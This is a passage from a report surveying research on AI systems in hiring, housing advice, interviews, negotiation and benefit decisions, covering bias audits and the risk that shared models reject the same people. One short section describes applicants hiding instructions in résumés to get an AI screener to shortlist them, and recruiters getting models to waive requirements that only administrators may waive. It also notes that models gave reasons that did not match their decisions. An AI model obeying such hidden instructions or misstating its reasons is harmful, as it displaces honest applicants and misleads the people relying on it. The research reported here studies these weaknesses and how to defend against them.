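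GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. It treated both applicants alike in 94 percent of pairs. In the others, it picked only the White-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named one 443 times. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

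Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and later came closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favoured White names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed almost no gap in 2026. But the older generation includes only one model, and the researchers did not test whether training caused the changes. A gap in either direction is unfair to the applicants it disadvantages. The results also suggest that an audit can go out of date quickly. New York City requires one a year, and a vendor could change the model behind its tool several times between audits.

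Two other studies found that applicants' names had little or no effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with caste. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models discriminate when they act as agents in hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, some combinations of model and instructions gave the lowest scores to names typical of White men. The differences were 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same prompt.

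Morla and colleagues also corrected an error that could affect other audits. If an unbiased model scores one résumé six times, each time under a name from a different group, its scores will still vary by chance. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores will average about 2.25 times the gap between two scores. An auditor who compares the six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs will therefore report bias where none exists. The researchers made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they took a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity.

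Their test provides less evidence about agents than its aim suggests. The models never searched for anything or contacted anyone. In one condition, a single model played both an advocate for the applicant and a sceptic. In another, it could ask for one more fact but never received it. Three of the four models came from the same company. An agent that looks up applicants online could learn far more about them than their names, and this test could not measure how it would use that information.

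### Bias before the final vote

Some experimental systems use a committee of AI agents with different roles to make hiring decisions. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one in which a technical lead, a colleague and a recruiter screen each résumé, and three executives consider the applicants who pass. One language model plays all the roles. The researchers changed one detail at a time in real anonymised résumés, such as the applicant's university, home city, hobbies or a gap in employment, and recorded what each agent wrote, scored and asked to investigate. They collected more than 311,000 records from three models.

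Hiring rates looked fairly balanced, but the agents treated applicants differently during the hiring process. Career gaps led agents to write suspicious private assessments and ask for sceptical checks, although they changed applicants' chances of being hired very little. An applicant's university and city sometimes affected how agents judged their ability. When the researchers told the agents to cite job-related evidence before treating a gap as a risk, and to apply the same standard to every check, the overall measure of unequal treatment fell by 72 percent and the hiring rate changed by less than two percentage points.

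The agents only requested checks and never carried them out, so no applicant had to answer anything. In a real system, the requests might become phone calls and demands for documents. Honest foreign claimants faced that kind of burden under Britain's fraud model for benefit advances, even where staff eventually paid them. The measure of unequal treatment relies partly on keywords and on the two strongest signals in each category, so it is more useful for finding a problem than for estimating its size. The result on career gaps is also relevant to the disability claim against Workday, because people who have been ill are more likely to have such gaps, but Zhao and colleagues did not test Workday's tools.

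### An agent for each side

*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compares ordinary screening with a procedure in which one AI agent represents the employer and another represents the applicant. Gao and Jiang used GPT-5.5 to help write a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each of 200 job postings. They then ran both procedures on the 600 résumé–job pairs, once with GPT-5.5 and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

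In the ordinary procedure, the model reads the résumé and the job posting once and gives two scores, one from the employer's point of view and one from the applicant's. The résumé passes if the average is at least 0.75. In the other procedure, the applicant's agent sees only the résumé and the employer's agent sees only the posting. The agents exchange messages, usually for about eight rounds, and then fixed rules decide the outcome. Under these rules, a high score from one side can't make up for a low score from the other. An applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would pass the first procedure and fail the second.

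| | One model call | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés that passed, GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| All résumés that passed, Opus 4.7 | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Borderline résumés that passed, GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 26.2% |
| Borderline résumés that passed, Opus 4.7 | 6.5% | 16.1% |

The borderline figures come from three runs on 191 résumés, and the others from a single run. Two agents were more lenient than a single call with borderline applicants overall. With Opus 4.7, however, they rejected 10 strong résumés that the single call had passed and accepted five strong ones that it had rejected.

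Gao and Jiang then lowered the pass mark for the single call until it advanced about as many borderline résumés as the agents did. The two procedures still picked largely different résumés, and no pass mark for the single call reproduced the agents' choices. With GPT-5.5, 43 résumés passed all three runs of the single call and 36 passed all three runs with agents, but only 24 were on both lists. With Opus 4.7, the numbers were 28, 20 and 12.

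Some of the agents' choices were also unstable. Twenty résumés had passed all three runs with the agents but not all three with the single call. When the researchers ran the agents three more times, 11 of these 20 passed every time, compared with 34 of the 36 résumés that both procedures had consistently chosen. An applicant in the first group could reach a recruiter one day and not the next with the same résumé. Résumés that only the single call had favoured were more stable, with 31 of 35 passing again, but the groups are small and may differ in difficulty. Among all the résumés each procedure had consistently chosen, the repeat rates were close, at 80 percent for the agents and 85 percent for the single call.

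The study can't show which procedure made better choices, because the résumés don't belong to real people, so there is no later job performance to compare. It also can't show that conversation caused the difference, since the procedures had different rules and the agents used about nine times as many model calls.

### Order, hidden instructions and explanations

How an employer words its request to the model can matter more than the applicant's name. Roy and colleagues asked models for the same judgement in six ways, including a pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected real differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. When models chose between two résumés, the order of the résumés affected the choice. An applicant can't know which position her résumé had, and an auditor who checks only for racial differences will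 miss the effect.

Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in a résumé, such as an instruction to shortlist them. Without safeguards, these succeeded about 96 percent of the time. Clearly separating the résumé's text from the employer's instructions cut this to below 6 percent. The researchers also had ordinary recruiters ask the model to waive requirements that only an administrator may waive. These requests succeeded about 65 percent of the time at first, and 1 percent once the model was given each user's permissions.

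Weak safeguards harm honest applicants if those who cheat take their places on the shortlist. The reasons the models gave also often did not match their decisions, so a rejected applicant who relies on them may prepare an appeal on the wrong grounds.

### Advice on where to live

American law bans estate agents from steering, which means directing people to different areas because of their race. Fair housing groups detect it by sending out testers who differ in race but ask for the same thing. Samad, Lam and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance ran an equivalent test on seven language models in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). They asked each model for five postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York for a home buyer who was Black, Hispanic, White or of unstated race. Some requests gave no other details, some added what the buyer wanted, and some also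 told the model to work out the buyer's priorities first. The researchers repeated each request 20 times.

Even when buyers stated no preferences, at least one model in each of the four cities directed Black buyers to areas with more Black residents, and at least one directed White buyers to areas with more White residents. Adding preferences usually increased the number of models that steered. When the request described a family, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers in Chicago mainly to majority-Black areas on the South Side, many of which had low incomes and high unemployment. They sent buyers of other races or no stated race who had the same preferences mostly to the North Side. Outside Houston, requests about budget and commuting seldom led to steering, perhaps because they left the models less to interpret.

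Houston also differed in that, for some requests, models steered Black and Hispanic buyers away from areas where their own group was larger, so a landlord or estate agent can't assume that test results from one city hold in another. Telling models to infer the buyer's priorities reduced steering for Black buyers in many cases but had uneven effects for other groups.

The newest of the seven models dates from early 2025, and Samad and colleagues ask others to repeat the test on current ones. The job screening results show that the direction of bias can change with a newer model. The tested models also had no internet access, whereas a chatbot connected to Zillow picks from real listings. The buyers in the test stated their race outright, which few people do, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations might infer it. Because the test covered buyers, its relevance to renters depends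 on whether models treat the two groups alike.

### Interviews by a voice agent

The best evidence of benefits comes from an experiment with real applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard language test.

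Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12 percent more likely to get an offer (about 9.7 percent of applicants, up from 8.7 percent). They were 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to have started and still be there after 30 days. People who started were therefore about as likely to stay as before, so the extra recruits were no worse a match by this measure. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Transcripts suggest that it drew out more job-relevant information.

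Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. This is evidence that many people, including those with weaker prospects, don't regard an AI interviewer as a burden. Applicants also rated the two kinds of interview similarly. But neither option let them keep the interview out of the company's records. If the number of vacancies was fixed, some of the extra offers might have come at the expense of other applicants. The experiment covers one type of job in one country and provides little evidence about systems that reject people without a human decision.

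### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In Gao and Jiang's test, the same model represented both the employer and the applicant. Outside the laboratory, one side may have a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models negotiate the prices of consumer products as buyer and seller. Different models got significantly different deals for the people they represented. Some went over budget or agreed to unreasonable prices.

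*Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar experiment with real goods at Anthropic, in which Claude models negotiated for employees who were buying and selling belongings. Employees represented by the stronger model got better deals on average, and those represented by the weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. But neither experiment involved wages or rents, and a colleague selling a bicycle can walk away more easily than someone who needs a flat by the end of the month.

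### Invented and real applicants

A test that changes only applicants' names can miss bias that enters a decision through other information. Suppose that a screener ignores names and passes 40 percent of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20 percent of those with a gap. If 15 percent of one group and 30 percent of another have gaps, the screener will pass 37 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second. The name test would find no difference, yet the actual difference of three points is as large as the biggest racial difference that Gao and colleagues measured. Whether it is unfair depends on whether people with gaps do the job worse, which a test with invented applicants cannot measure. Tests on past cases also missed the bias in Amsterdam's fraud model.

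Employers also rarely rely on a model's answer alone. They choose their own settings, and a recruiter may overrule the software or follow it. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed résumé reviewers' decisions. Testing only the model cannot show how often recruiters in a particular company are influenced this way.

Constructed tests also don't measure how much a rejection harms the applicant. If a software engineer with three other interviews and a cleaner whose benefit depends on finding work received the same score, a test would count them equally. Tests exclude people who gave up applying because they expected a machine to reject them. Jabarian and Henkel came closer by following real job applicants, but they did not report what happened to those who got no offer.

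Companies that sell the software are better placed to study real applicants. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs in Mobley's case asked for the results, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results.

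## What the record predicts for AI agents as gatekeepers

Few studies have followed people whose job, home or benefit depended on an AI agent. Even in Jabarian and Henkel's interview experiment in the Philippines, the agent asked the questions but human recruiters made the decisions. Forecasts rest mainly on what happened when employers, landlords and benefit agencies adopted scanners, scores and simple rules. That record supports five predictions, each of which later evidence could contradict.

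### Deeper monitoring where leaving costs more

Employers who use agents to supervise staff will collect more data on workers with worse alternatives, and act on it more often, even when the jobs are the same. An agent can read every message and listen to every call, which no supervisor has time to do. At the Chinese car plant that Cai, Luo and Wang studied, extra supervision lost money only because more people quit, a loss that employers can avoid when workers have nowhere better to go. Theory also implies that where a minimum wage or pay scale fixes wages, monitoring gets more effort from people with less to fall back on.

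This is the least certain of the five predictions. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers save least by monitoring trapped workers, who already fear dismissal. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that cleaners and labourers, among the worst-paid workers in Europe, reported the fewest kinds of monitoring. Meta chose to record its well-paid American staff. If agents become cheap enough, employers may monitor everyone.

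The closure of a large local employer would test the prediction. If the remaining companies in that town then monitored workers no more closely than they monitored workers in the same jobs at their other sites, the prediction would be wrong.

### Who pays for mistakes

When an agent wrongly refuses someone or cuts off a payment, that person will lose more than the gatekeeper, unless an appeal takes only days and the payment or tenancy continues in the meantime. Michigan collected penalties from people who learned of its fraud accusations too late to appeal. Arkansas cut disabled people's home care before anyone had reviewed the decisions. In Britain, a wrong flag on a request for a benefit advance usually delayed the money by only a day or so.

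Agencies can object that paying people during an appeal is expensive and encourages hopeless appeals. Suppose an agent stops 1,000 payments of $200 a week and is wrong about 100 of them. If payments stop at once and appeals take ten weeks, those 100 people go without a total of $200,000. If payments continue and all 1,000 people appeal, the agency pays $1.8 million to the other 900 and has to try to recover it. If appeals took two days, that sum would fall to about $51,000. Most of the expense therefore comes from slow appeals, which agents could shorten by checking evidence quickly.

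The prediction would be wrong if people an agent had wrongly cut off, who faced slow appeals and received no interim payment, had no more debt, rent arrears or illness a year later than similar people it had not cut off.

### Reuse of data for discipline

Records that an agent collects for service, safety or training will end up in warnings, dismissals, evictions and fraud cases. MacMillan found housing authorities that took federal safety grants for cameras and used the footage to punish minor lease breaches. The devices that truckers had to install to record their driving hours also had features that let employers watch the drivers. People also tell an agent things that a camera cannot record. A renter might ask a landlord's chatbot whether her partner can stay for a month, and the landlord could later search the conversation for evidence of an unauthorised guest.

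MacMillan's cases don't show how often reuse happens. Some gatekeepers limit it, as Charlottesville's housing officials did with their footage. Courts can limit it too. France's highest administrative court objected to how long Amazon kept its scanner data. Reuse can also help the person recorded, for example when a log shows that a conveyor stopped and the packer was not idle.

To test the prediction, researchers could take a random sample of systems that gatekeepers bought for some other purpose and check three years later whether their logs had appeared in disciplinary cases or evictions. If hardly any had, the prediction would be wrong.

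### Harm that averages hide

AI agents' overall results will look acceptable even though most of their mistakes affect a minority of people. Audits of a whole system will often miss this.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play short online games. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to recognise people who play like current employees in that role, and the model decides whether to recommend each applicant. Under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline, a group's selection rate can prompt an investigation if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate.

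Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But when the researchers tested each position with enough data separately, 10.6 percent failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. The researchers point out that a system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still show equal rates overall. New York City's guidance on hiring audits includes an example that appears to pool data from different employers, which could hide the same kind of gap.

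The researchers corrected for the positions that would fail by chance. Without the correction, the figure is 17.6 percent. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race. The researchers also had no data on who would have done the jobs well, so they could not tell whether fairer models were available.

Several agents working together may be harder still to audit. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers in networks of language models with biased ones and tracked how the other agents' decisions changed. Standard fairness measures could change little even when many decisions changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The agents predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission, and all saw the same information, so a real hiring process could behave differently.

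An agent that concentrates its errors on a small group can still treat that group better than the previous system did. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants in every group, and an agent wrongly refuses 8 percent of a small group and 2 percent of everyone else, the small group has reason to complain about the gap but is better off than before. An auditor therefore needs to know how the previous system treated that group. The prediction that harm will be concentrated would fail if auditors broke results down by job, site and group and found no more large gaps than chance would produce.

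### One refusal becoming many

If gatekeepers use the same or similar models, a person whom one of them refuses will be more likely to face refusal from the others. Researchers call this outcome homogenisation. Suppose that ten employers each reject half of all applicants:

| How the ten employers decide | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 0.1% |
| Five use one model and five use another, unrelated one | 25% |
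| All use one model with the same cut-off | 50% |

Each employer still rejects half of its applicants in every row, so an audit of one employer would find nothing unusual. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the problem as the share of people whom every gatekeeper fails, divided by the share expected if the decisions were independent. This ratio is 512 in the last row of the table.

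In experiments, models that shared training data generally failed the same people more often, but models adapted from the same large general model did not always do so. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people most often. Two employers may therefore reject the same people even if they buy from different companies, and sharing a supplier does not mean that they will.

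Sharing a ranking can hurt employers as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own judgement or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. Each firm gains by buying the ranking whatever the other does, but the average quality of the two hires can fall when both buy it. This is because the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list and is affected by the same mistakes, whereas its own assessors would have judged the remaining candidates afresh.

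Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason does limited harm if other employers judge differently. But when one system applies the same reason across an industry, the applicant has nowhere left to apply, even if the system treats racial groups equally.

The pymetrics data contain signs that the models tended to reject the same people. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42 percent would have produced about 3 percent. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, which used a variety of screening methods.

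Part of the reason may be that Pymetrics kept a person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, much as an old eviction record follows a tenant from one landlord to the next. When the researchers had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 plausible positions to cut the chance of failing them all to below 0.1 percent. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

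Language models from different companies also tend to agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3 percent if the models' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

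Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, traced some of the agreement to post-training, the stage that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. The share of applicants whom at least nine models usually passed over rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Most of the increase reflects agreement about something other than race, sex or age, probably skills and experience, and much of that agreement may be correct. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the share usually passed over by at least nine models was 20.1 percent among applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5 percent among those aged 22 to 35.

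### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared models need not exclude more people from work. Suppose the ten employers in the table have 50 jobs each and 1,000 people apply. If the employers judge independently, 999 people pass at least one screen, but only 500 can get jobs. If they share a model, 500 people pass every screen and fill the 500 jobs. Either way, 500 people get no job. Employers also turn to lower-ranked candidates as better ones accept other offers, so the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next.

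Shared models may help the people who do get jobs. When Kim and colleagues limited each simulated firm to one hire, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a model of a hiring market that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

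This argument is right about the number of people without work, so the prediction has to be about who they are and how long they stay unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan expect a good algorithm to update its ranking as people gain credentials or perform well at work. However, someone every employer has turned down has no recent work to show, and long unemployment makes future interviews less likely. In Zhao and colleagues' test of hiring agents, the agents privately assessed gaps in employment as suspicious. A bad score could therefore lead to an employment gap that counts against the person in the next assessment.

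The argument also applies less well outside work. Benefits have no fixed number of places, so wrongly refusing one person doesn't mean another gets paid. A claimant usually deals with a single agency anyway, so one faulty rule is enough to exclude her everywhere. Flats are limited, as jobs are, but someone every landlord refuses still needs a place to live.

To test the prediction, researchers would need to follow the same applicants across employers or landlords that use different suppliers. The prediction would be wrong if the share of applicants whom everyone refused matched what independent decisions would produce. Even if that share were higher, the harm would be much smaller if different people were out of work each year.

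### How capable agents could break the pattern

Better agents could weaken some of these predictions more than others. Mistakes and shared biases depend partly on the model, but a gatekeeper's rules determine whether payment continues during an appeal and who can see the data.

Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS caused some of the worst harm, and both were far cruder than today's agents. Robodebt averaged a café worker's pay, but a capable agent could notice that her shifts were irregular and ask her employer for the payroll records. In the Philippines, AI interviews led to more job offers, and the recruits were no more likely to leave within a month. Amsterdam's fraud model did no better than caseworkers, but unlike an agent, it could not ask anyone questions.

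South Africa's bank check counts money from a relative as income. An agent could also ask the applicant what the money was for and look at the receipt. This would help her only if the rules let her answer change the result, and South Africa's appeals did not accept new evidence. But gatekeepers have reason to distrust what applicants tell them. In Roy and colleagues' tests, instructions hidden in résumés nearly always worked on unprotected models, so an agency may demand documents that honest people don't have.

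People could use agents of their own. An agent could read a benefit notice the day it arrived, draft the appeal before the deadline, or search every night for a packing job with a slower pace. If it found one, the worker would have a better alternative to her current job, and her employer would have more reason to treat her well. This is the strongest reason to doubt that monitoring will be most intrusive where people now seem trapped.

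How much such help achieves depends partly on whether gatekeepers use the same model. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, when firms chose at random, an applicant who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as one who sent only one. When all the firms used the same model, she was only about twice as likely. An agent that helps someone apply widely therefore helps least where one model dominates, although people without such an agent are also at less of a disadvantage there. Where jobs are scarce, she may get a job at another applicant's expense. More applications will also give employers more reason to screen by machine. Pymetrics's clients already received an average of 2,404 applications for each position.

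The two sides may not have equally good agents. A large landlord can spread the cost of a good agent over thousands of lettings, while a tenant needs one for a single flat. The tenant may not notice that her agent is worse, just as the people represented by the weaker model in Anthropic's Project Deal did not notice. Cheap, capable agents for everyone would narrow the gap in quality.

An AI agent acting for a tenant or applicant would not give that person control of the procedure. In Gao and Jiang's test, an applicant's agent talked to an employer's agent only if the résumé listed at least 10 percent of the skills named in the job posting. This rule rejected 203 of 600 applications. Gao and Jiang had designed 194 of these as clear mismatches, but the other nine were borderline, and even a very capable agent would have had no chance to argue for them.
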